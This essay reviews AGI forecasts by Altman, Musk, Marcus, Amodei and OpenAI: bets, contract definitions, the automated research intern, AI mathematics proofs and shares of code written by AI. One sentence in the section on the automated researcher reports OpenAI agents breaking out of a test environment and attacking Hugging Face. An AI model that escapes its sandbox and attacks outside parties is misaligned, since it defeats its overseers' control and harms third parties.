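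The day after Musk's 2022 forecast, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029. AI would have to pass at least three of five tests that Marcus had drawn up with the computer scientist Ernest Davis: understanding films, understanding novels, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake and other supporters raised the total to $500,000, but Musk did not reply.

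In April 2024 Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million that AI superior to the smartest individual humans would not arrive by the end of 2025, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Marcus reports in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that Musk did not answer and that his representatives did not respond when The Wall Street Journal asked. Marcus offered another $1 million after the August 2026 post and again got no response.

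Musk's silence is only weak evidence that he doubted his own forecasts. A million dollars means little to him, and accepting would have given a critic publicity. Marcus wrote that he wouldn't have taken the 2024 bet in Musk's place either, because the claim was so strong. More importantly, a bet would have required both sides to agree in advance on what "smarter than any human" meant.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

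Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI after six years. On 30 December 2024, the two agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions; learn a new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
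| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The list includes every test from 2022 except cooking, one of the five, because the two left out physical tasks. They also agreed that ten completely separate systems would not count, although some tailoring to each task is allowed. The cost per task should be modest, with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort as a guide. A jointly chosen panel will judge the results. Under a later clarification, the proof task requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

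Even if AI can do all six tasks in the first two groups, it must also do two of the four hardest for Brundage to win. Almost nobody can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, and one commenter objected that those tasks demand more than AGI. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but a score of seven would not be strong evidence against it.

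Brundage staked $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000, odds that would normally favor Brundage only if he were more than 91 percent confident of winning. However, both promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 percent chance of winning.

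Marcus also forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor judged this correct, saying that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but could not do any four. A commenter replied that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could probably pass the coding task as well. Two tasks would still be well short of the five needed to prove Marcus wrong, so his forecast was correct.

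It is less clear how many of the tasks AI can do now. On 2 September 2026 Marcus put the number at "approximately zero", but he is a party to the bet and did not go through the tasks one by one. His count is also lower than Taylor's assessment of the much weaker models of late 2025. Part of the difference may come from words such as "reliably", which let a strict judge fail a system that usually succeeds.

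His count also came before the major proofs that AI produced in the autumn. These make two of the hardest tasks look more achievable, but neither is settled. The judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, and the proof task involves converting other people's papers rather than finding new results. The count is probably above zero by now, but the judges don't have to rule until after the end of 2027.

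## OpenAI's dates for AGI

Sam Altman's forecasts are harder to score than Musk's because few of them give a date for AGI. Only two of his best-known statements do. In January 2025 he said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second presidential term, and in August 2026 he said that OpenAI would have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Several of his other remarks that news outlets have reported as AGI forecasts either have no deadline or are about something else.

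| Statement | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024: superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days" | Somewhere in the 2030s | Undecidable |
| November 2024: AGI is something to be excited about in 2025 | None | Not a forecast |
| January 2025: OpenAI knows how to build AGI | None | Not a forecast |
| January 2025: AGI will probably arrive in this presidential term | 20 January 2029 | Open |
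| September 2025: models will do things that people cannot | 2030 | Hit |
| August 2026: OpenAI will have an internal system that Altman would call AGI | 31 December 2026 | Undecidable as worded; open on the charter's definition |

### Altman's statements in 2024 and 2025

In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", but that it might take longer. Two thousand days from the essay is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032 and five thousand is June 2038. Because he only called it possible, he would not be wrong even if superintelligence had not appeared by June 2038.

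The supposed forecast of AGI in 2025 comes from a November 2024 interview in which Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, asked Altman what he was excited about in 2025. Altman answered AGI, and then said he was expecting a child. Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman claims AGI is coming in 2025* treated the answer as a prediction. So did Robb's *Sam Altman AGI Prediction Boldly Claims Machines Will Think Like Us*, though it ends by cautioning that AGI won't be built in a year "or maybe even 10".

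Altman's one-word answer was probably not a forecast. Someone can be excited in 2025 about work that will take much longer, and earlier in the interview he had said that reaching AGI would still take a huge amount of work. OpenAI was then using a five-level scale that, according to Tom's Guide, runs from chatbots at level 1 to AGI at level 5, defined as an AI that can do all the work of an organisation independently. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were just bringing the company to level 2, so predicting AGI in 2025 would have meant predicting three more levels within 14 months, an extraordinary claim. Still, the headlines had some basis, because Tan had asked about 2025 and Altman didn't correct the impression. If the answer is counted as a forecast, it was wrong, because no AI could run an organisation by itself at the end of 2025.

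In December 2024, Altman guessed that OpenAI would reach AGI "sooner than most people in the world think" and that it would "matter much less" (Heath, *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*). Less than two years earlier, OpenAI had written that AGI could "elevate humanity". If AGI changes little when it arrives, it will be harder to tell whether it has arrived.

In a blog post the following month, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* treated this as a forecast for 2025 and confused AGI with superintelligence. The post gave no date for AGI, and mentioned 2025 as the year in which the first AI agents might join the workforce. Futurism noted that the "traditional" understanding of AGI was itself unclear, and that the message suited a company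 that needed money for computing power. Two weeks later, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had not built AGI and that people should lower their expectations.

In the same month, he told Bloomberg that AGI would probably be developed before Trump's term ended. He also told Trump privately that the industry would deliver it in that time, according to a New York Times report cited by Axios. The forecast has a firm deadline of 20 January 2029 and covers every company, not just OpenAI, but it doesn't define AGI.

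Altman made his most accurate forecast without mentioning AGI. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". Fortune (2025) called this his boldest prediction yet about when AI would surpass human intelligence. But AI can do things people cannot while still failing at much of what they can do, and Altman acknowledged in the same interview that AI might still be unable to do some things people find easy.

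Models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the forecast came true at least three years early. The objection that people might have found the proofs eventually would apply to almost any discovery. If "very surprised" means that Altman gave the event a 95 percent probability, his Brier score is 0.0025. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he also told Die Welt that discoveries humans could not make on their own would become "very plausible" in another couple of years. They took about one year, so he was slightly too cautious.

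### The Microsoft contract

For several years, OpenAI could have cut off Microsoft, its largest investor, from its best models by declaring that it had built AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, but its licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had reached AGI. Exclusivity deals from 2023 also ran until OpenAI officially declared AGI, so The Verge's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says 'we know how to build AGI'* suggested that a looser definition of AGI might benefit OpenAI.

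Microsoft seems to have protected itself against this. In December 2024 the press reported that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits. Unlike the charter's definition, this test includes a number, but it measures commercial success rather than intelligence. An AI that could do every human job might earn little if competitors sold the same thing cheaply, while a much narrower product could make $100 billion with a monopoly. Because a system only has to be "capable" of generating the profits, someone would also have to estimate them before it had earned them. At the time OpenAI was losing money, and Altman said it was losing money even on its $200-a-month subscriptions.

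In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A verified declaration would now have less effect, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel confirmed AGI, and its access to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

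The companies later revised the agreement again and removed the trigger. At a press briefing in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

This removed OpenAI's financial reason to declare AGI too early. It also removed the panel, the only outside body that would have had formal authority to judge whether OpenAI had built AGI. OpenAI now risks very little by declaring AGI, because Microsoft no longer has anything to lose and so has no reason to dispute the claim.

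### Altman and Brockman in 2026

Altman said in a Forbes profile that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told the magazine that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". AGI would still need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", according to the excerpt in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

In July 2026, Sam Altman said on the podcast Invest Like the Best that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. In the same interview, he admitted that he was perhaps too confident about the company's progress and its next models. Later that month he said that the singularity had arrived, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to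 understand or control, and it is usually thought to come after AGI.

In a TIME interview published on 26 August, Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of 2026 that he would call AGI (Heath, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, 2026). Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) described this as an estimate that the company would declare AGI "achieved internally" by December. The two differ slightly, because Altman could consider a system AGI without the company declaring it.

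Within days, Altman reportedly dismissed the term. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) quotes him as saying on a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and that he would call it "an irrelevant marketing term". The blog post is a weak source and seems to be machine-written, but the remark is plausible, since Altman had said in August 2025 that AGI was not a very useful term. He nevertheless continued to use it, telling Allen (2026), in *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, that the ability of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, to invent things was "a very AGI-like thing".

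OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, eight days after the TIME interview. Brockman told reporters that people might come to see it as the arrival of AGI, and ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he gave the answer about the contract.

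If Brockman was right, Altman's forecast came true almost four months early, and the one about the presidential term also came true. Brockman's evidence at the launch was impressive but inconclusive. Fried reported that OpenAI said Astra could lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city scene and draft a tax return, and had helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. These examples, which OpenAI chose itself, show a wide range of skills, but not how often Astra does such work better than a professional would, or for how much of the economy that is true.

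In mid-November a clip circulated that gave the false impression that Altman had announced OpenAI had achieved AGI. At a conference held by the news outlet Semafor, the interviewer had asked him whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own more capable successors. According to 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Altman answered that it was hard to draw a clear line, as with AGI, where one couldn't say there had been none before and now suddenly there was. He added that OpenAI was using AI to speed up work on its next models, but AI was "absolutely not" designing them without human supervision.

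Altman gave no date for AGI in his latest statement either, on a podcast released on 6 December. He said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). In July he had said that the singularity had already arrived. He also said on the podcast that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029, the year when the presidential term in his earlier forecast ends.

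### Testing the end-of-2026 forecast

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. If that includes physical work, the forecast for the end of 2026 will almost certainly fail. No robot can yet replace most builders, nurses or cooks, and a new language model inside OpenAI would not change that by 31 December.

The forecast has a much better chance if only work done on a computer counts. The best models succeed at week-long software tasks about half the time, but mistakes are harder to notice in most office work than in software. Altman told Die Welt in 2025 that he could easily imagine AI doing 30 to 40 percent of the economy's tasks in the "not very distant future". That is less than half, so it isn't "most". The comparison is rough because businesses may be slow to hand over tasks that AI already does better than people.

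Outsiders also can't examine a system that exists only inside OpenAI. They may be able to judge it later, if the company releases it in 2027 and shows that it had the same system in December 2026. Until then, the forecast will most likely count as a miss under the charter, though there is some uncertainty about computer work.

Altman's actual forecast is easier to satisfy because he also judges whether it came true. No test result or economic statistic could prove it wrong. It fails only if he says that no system at OpenAI deserves to be called AGI, and he can avoid that by choosing a looser definition. He had already said in the Forbes profile that OpenAI had basically built AGI, and Brockman said within eight days of the TIME interview that he believed OpenAI had reached it. Druggan's bet on AI mathematics avoids this problem because the judge, Daniel Litt, is not one of the bettors.

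A forecast that can hardly fail also provides little information when it succeeds. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Altman will call a system AGI if it meets the charter's definition, and a 70 percent chance if it doesn't. Someone who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely should, after hearing him say it, raise the chance that the system qualifies only from 50 to 56 percent:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.56

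If an expert panel would approve 80 percent of qualifying systems and 5 percent of unqualified ones, its approval would raise the chance to 94 percent. All these figures are invented, but they illustrate how much evidence was lost when the contract stopped requiring a panel.

The risk to Altman's reputation would make his word more reliable only if people could later show that a claim was false, and they would need an agreed definition of AGI to do that. He did withdraw the Forbes remark, which suggests that he feels some pressure to be accurate, but calling the remark "spiritual" seems to have done him little harm.

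Altman also has some control over whether his forecasts come true. At the Semafor event he said that OpenAI could have gone further with self-improvement but had slowed down because it couldn't guarantee safety. In December he called for limits on how far and how fast AI may improve itself, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* that he wants AI companies to agree on these limits together. If they do, AGI could arrive later than he predicted even though he was right about what was technically possible. His forecasts would still be wrong, because he predicted when AGI would arrive without attaching a condition about safety, but the miss would be weaker evidence of poor judgement about the technology than one caused by slow research.

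### AGI as a gradual passage

The best defence of Altman's vagueness is that AGI has no single date. In July he described progress as an exponential curve with no one tipping point, according to a summary by the Chinese site Ifeng. He made the same point about AGI in his answer at the Semafor event. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Even Siegler, who mocked the "AGI era" announcement, doubts that there will be a single moment when everything changes.

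AI's abilities arrive years apart, so the date of AGI depends on how many of them the definition requires. AI became better than any one person at answering exam questions by about 2025 and could do week-long software tasks in 2026, but it still can't do most physical jobs. Suppose AI outperforms people at 40 percent of all work today and gains ten percentage points a year. Someone whose threshold is 50 percent will expect AGI in one year, and someone whose threshold is 90 percent will expect it in five, though they agree about everything AI can do.

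A gradual change can still be forecast. The law sets an age of adulthood even though children grow up gradually, and Altman could similarly choose a share of work and say when AI will reach that share. Or he could give two dates, one for when a reasonable person might first call AI general and one for when no reasonable person would deny it. The gap between them would show how gradual he expects the change to be. He has come closest to a firm test in a conversation with the physicist David Deutsch, when they discussed whether an AI that solved quantum gravity and could explain how it did so would count as general intelligence.

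The defence also weakens Altman's own forecasts. If nobody can say when AI becomes AGI, nobody can say whether it did so by the end of 2026 or during a presidential term. Altman could answer that his dates were only rough guides to a period of rapid change. That would be reasonable, but then he shouldn't get credit for accuracy if OpenAI announces AGI just before the end of 2026. OpenAI has been more precise about narrower goals. For example, it aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026, and Altman said that month that it had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *'We now have an AI research intern'*).

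## OpenAI's dated research milestones

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman warned that the company "may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern.

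### What OpenAI promised

In the livestream, OpenAI gave a month for the intern but no clear test. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Pachocki described a tool that would form hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results with little supervision. He may have meant the 2028 researcher, because another summary, *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, mentions independent projects only for 2028. In that summary, the intern only has to speed up researchers' work considerably by using a great deal of computing power. But in the first account, the intern itself had to complete whole pieces of work from start to finish and reliably propose the next experiments.

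It is also unclear how confident OpenAI was. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman called an intern by September "plausible". That word would fit a probability of 30 percent. The Information reported that OpenAI expected to have one, which is a stronger commitment.

Pachocki was more specific in March 2026, saying the intern would be a system to which researchers could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days", according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026). OpenAI's September announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), qualified this description. It defined an intern as a system that could carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition no longer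 included proposing experiments.

### The evidence for the intern

The most widely reported figure was that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. This figure measures agents' running time, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, took it to mean three days of research output for each human day. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, explains that it equals 24.8 hours of combined agent time per eight-hour workday, with many agents running at once. An agent that spends six hours on a failed attempt adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours on a successful attempt.

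The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company had much more computing power by then. Researchers asked human colleagues for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding help sessions to work on other improvements. These changes suggest agents had become useful, but a very good assistant for small jobs could have produced all of them.

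OpenAI's evidence on whole tasks was less favorable. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome. In the announcement, OpenAI did not state how often agents completed tasks lasting a few days, the length the definition covers.

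In October, agents succeeded without help on 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 23 and 13 percent in March, according to a November update covered in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Part of the rise may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. If the odds of success keep falling at the same rate each time the task length doubles, agents would complete a three-day task unaided about 18 percent of the time. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, and unaided completion is a stricter test than OpenAI's definition, which allows human direction.

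METR's outside tests were more favourable. Recent models could complete some of the week-long tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Those tasks, like the ones in OpenAI's definition, are mostly well specified, but OpenAI's researchers may ask for things that are harder to specify.

The intern forecast came true by the September definition, but it looks more like a miss if the standard is reliable work from start to finish, because agents still needed a lot of help with tasks shorter than a day.

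### A target that OpenAI graded itself

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published its own assessment. This is true, but at least part of the definition existed six months before the deadline, when Pachocki told a journalist about the few-days criterion. OpenAI also published the intervention figures, which a company that only wanted to look successful would probably have left out.

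The word "can" is a bigger problem, because OpenAI never said how often an intern has to succeed. A system that completes a three-day task one time in ten might qualify. A required success rate on a fixed set of tasks would have removed most of the doubt, even if OpenAI had still done the grading.

Outsiders could also have checked the result. In November, METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, using the company's internal data. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

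### The automated researcher due in March 2028

OpenAI's next target, an automated researcher, is vaguer than the intern was. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman said in the livestream that he would rather build an automated researcher and define what that means than find a definition of AGI that satisfies everyone. Kahn describes the researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI's September announcement describes a researcher that works "under human supervision", which is easier to achieve than the independence the livestream seemed to promise. Tokenfeed's *openai discovers humans are in fact worth keeping around*, a satirical and therefore weak source, quotes a post in which Altman and Pachocki expect AI to do only "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research.

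Choosing what to study is still mostly a human job. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote for OpenAI's researchers between January and August. In interviews for the November update, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

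Safety concerns could also delay the automated researcher. In July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. It says it will slow down or stop again if it can't make its systems safe enough. The forecast is still unresolved, and whether it is judged correct in 2028 may again depend on a definition that OpenAI hasn't written yet.

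### Discoveries in 2026

OpenAI's forecasts about scientific discovery became more cautious during 2025. In June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called this bold, depending on what the words meant. In the October livestream, Altman expected "small new discoveries" by 2026 and thought "big ones" were possible by 2028. Nine days later, in *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI predicted only "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond", but said it could be wrong.

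None of these forecasts included a test for whether it had come true. Almost any new and true finding could count as a very small discovery, so the 2026 forecast was nearly certain to come true.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 372 results from an unreleased model. Each result solved, or made substantial progress on, a problem in mathematics or theoretical computer science that specialists had not been able to solve. One agent working from one prompt produced almost all of the results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Human guidance during the work therefore can't explain much of the success. The count doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out the problems on which the model failed.

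A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* had included computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. For those, people mainly still need to check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

The most important of these results for computer science concerns multiplying square matrices, which are grids of numbers. Computers do this constantly, including when they run AI models. Each number in the answer combines a row of one grid with a column of the other. For grids with *n* rows and *n* columns, the schoolbook method needs *n* multiplications for each of the *n*² numbers in the answer, or *n*³ in total.

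In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. To multiply larger matrices, one can cut each into four quarters, treat the quarters as single numbers, and multiply the quarters in the same way. Doubling the size of the matrices then increases the work by a factor of seven instead of eight, so the work for *n*-by-*n* matrices grows roughly as *n*<sup>2.81</sup>. For more than fifty years, researchers tried to find the lowest possible exponent.

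| Method or bound | Exponent | Increase in work when the size doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best known before October 2026 | About 2.37 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI's model, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| The value many researchers expected | 2 | 4 times |

Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the best known exponent by less than 0.01. OpenAI's model lowered it by about 0.12 in one step. On 24 November OpenAI released a second, 111-page paper in which the model proved that 2.25, or 9/4, is the exact limit. Lowering the exponent takes only one better method, but proving that it can't go any lower requires ruling out every possible method. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the result contradicts researchers' long-held conjecture that multiplying two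 large matrices can be done with hardly more work than writing them out.

Others have checked both parts. In late October the computer scientist Amir Shpilka published his own account of the faster method, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). The November proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. The site Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt that version and ran it through two separate checkers, which both accepted it (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). The exponent describes how work grows for very large matrices, so the discovery won't necessarily make any existing computer faster.

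The November paper also contained a discovery that OpenAI had overlooked. On the way to its main result, the model proved that a simpler problem, deciding whether all *n* items in a list are different, requires a number of steps that grows faster than *n*. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, researchers had wanted a result of this kind since the 1970s, and two outside mathematicians recognised its importance after the paper was published.

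### Whether OpenAI was too cautious

Altman's forecast of novel insights and OpenAI's forecast of very small discoveries both came true. If "expect" means 80 percent, the second has an excellent Brier score of 0.04. But that score doesn't account for the size of the discoveries, which OpenAI greatly underestimated. An answer to a question that had been open since 1969 is a significant discovery by any ordinary standard, and it came more than a year before 2028, the earliest date for which OpenAI had been "pretty confident".

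OpenAI never said that significant discoveries were impossible before 2028, so the forecast wasn't strictly wrong. But a reader in November 2025 would reasonably have concluded that they were unlikely in 2026. If OpenAI had put the chance of such discoveries in 2026 at 10 percent, its Brier score would have been 0.81.

OpenAI's 2028 forecast was about discoveries in general, and proofs of new theorems are discoveries. One can still defend the date by arguing that mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, since a computer can check a proof without a laboratory, while a new drug needs years of trials. OpenAI's post mentioned drug development, materials science and climate modelling, and 2028 may still turn out to be about right for those fields. Whether a proof explains anything is also disputed, but that matters for David Deutsch's test of general intelligence, not for this forecast.

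Part of the mistake may have come from measuring difficulty by how long a task takes people. The same post predicted that AI would "soon" do tasks that take a person days or weeks, which was about right. It also said that OpenAI did not know how to think about tasks that would take centuries. Nobody knows how long an open problem would take a person, because nobody has solved it, and a model that still failed at many half-day research tasks could solve some open problems.

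OpenAI was not alone in expecting slower progress. Taylor's review includes a 2025 bet between the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu and the mathematician Daniel Litt. Besiroglu bet that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for one of the field's top journals, at no more than $100,000 each, so he too thought it might need until 2030.

### Agents that "join the workforce"

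In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps instead of only answering a question. The word "might" makes the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong. Setting that word aside, an outsider could have tested the forecast on 31 December 2025 by checking whether companies were giving agents real work and whether the agents had measurably changed the output of at least some companies.

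The first part came true, mainly in programming. In June 2025 Altman wrote that agents able to do "real cognitive work" had arrived, though he was judging his own forecast. Independent programmers noticed a jump in the quality of coding models late in the year. Willison (2026) quotes a February 2026 post by one of them, Max Woolf, who wrote that the best coding models since Anthropic's Opus 4.5 were ten times better than those released months earlier. Woolf had given them complex jobs that would have taken him months, and they kept doing them correctly.

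There is much less evidence for the second part. At the start of 2026, the typical OpenAI researcher used coding agents only "in modest amounts", and until June, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. If agents had barely changed work at the company that makes them, they had probably not changed output much at ordinary businesses. Taylor's review also includes a 2025 expert forecast that the share of work hours done with AI's help would rise from 2 percent to 18 percent by 2030. The 2 percent presumably includes ordinary chatbot use, so the share for agents would have been even smaller.

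The forecast cannot be settled as worded, because a few software firms may have produced noticeably more in 2025 because of agents, and on a generous reading one clear case would be enough. On the plain reading the forecast was wrong, since agents did not measurably change what companies in general produced that year.

The change came to software soon afterwards. Willison, a programmer who follows these tools closely, wrote in September that coding agents took off in 2026, at OpenAI and almost everywhere else. By October, agents at OpenAI ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. Altman was about right on when agents could do useful work, but at least several months too early on when companies would depend on them.

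## Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code

In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a forecast about programming that, unlike most forecasts of AGI, included a number and a deadline only months away. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had asked him what AI would do to jobs. Amodei answered that the world was not far from AI "writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" of it. The quotations come from the Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

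The deadline for the first claim was 10 September 2025, and for the second, 10 March 2026. Amodei hedged the second claim with "may", which many people missed. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, quoted the "may" correctly, but Fortune's photo caption for the article left it out. Fore also reported that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disagreed with Amodei and expected AI to write 20 to 30 percent of code.

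### Whose code, and which lines

"The code" could mean all the code in the world or only Anthropic's. The first is the more natural reading, because Froman had asked about employment in general and Amodei went on to say that AI would eventually do everything people can in every industry. Amodei's introduction to the forecast, "what we are finding", supports the second, because it suggests he was generalising from his own company.

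AI's share of code also depends on whether the count includes only merged code, which is code added to a shared codebase that colleagues use or that runs in a product. Programmers also produce a lot of code that they never merge, such as a script that draws one graph and is then thrown away. AI is especially good at such scripts, so its share is higher if every line counts.

### What had happened by autumn 2025

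In September 2025 The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. It estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40 percent of all code but 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but better sources also put the share far below 90 percent. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of their code in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

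Amodei defended the forecast by citing Anthropic's own code. In September he said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of it. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

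That October, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examined these statements in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and concluded that the forecast had failed. He estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of merged lines across Anthropic and around 90 percent on a minority of teams. If all useful code counted, including scripts run only once, he thought the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50. He also criticised Amodei for not clearly withdrawing the phrase "absolutely true", which journalists had repeated without the qualification.

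Greenblatt relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check his estimate, but it fits figures that Anthropic published later. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. A rise to about half in eight months was a large change, and Krishna's estimate would have been much too low for Anthropic.

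### The figures for 2026

Around January 2026 Anthropic reported in *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* that its teams were writing 70 to 90 percent of their code "with Claude Code assistance". This is a looser measure, because code can count as assisted even if a person wrote much of it. Amodei said on a podcast early that year that his forecast had "happened, at least at some places", including Anthropic (transcript in Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

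Anthropic gave a more precise figure in June, reporting that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the lines of code the company merged in May. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that its leaders' estimates of 90 percent or more also covered scripts and experimental code. Greenblatt had drawn the same distinction. The remaining merged lines included some that other software had generated automatically and some that Claude had written but Anthropic had failed to trace to it. If those made up half of the remainder, Claude had already written about 90 percent of the lines written by either Claude or a person.

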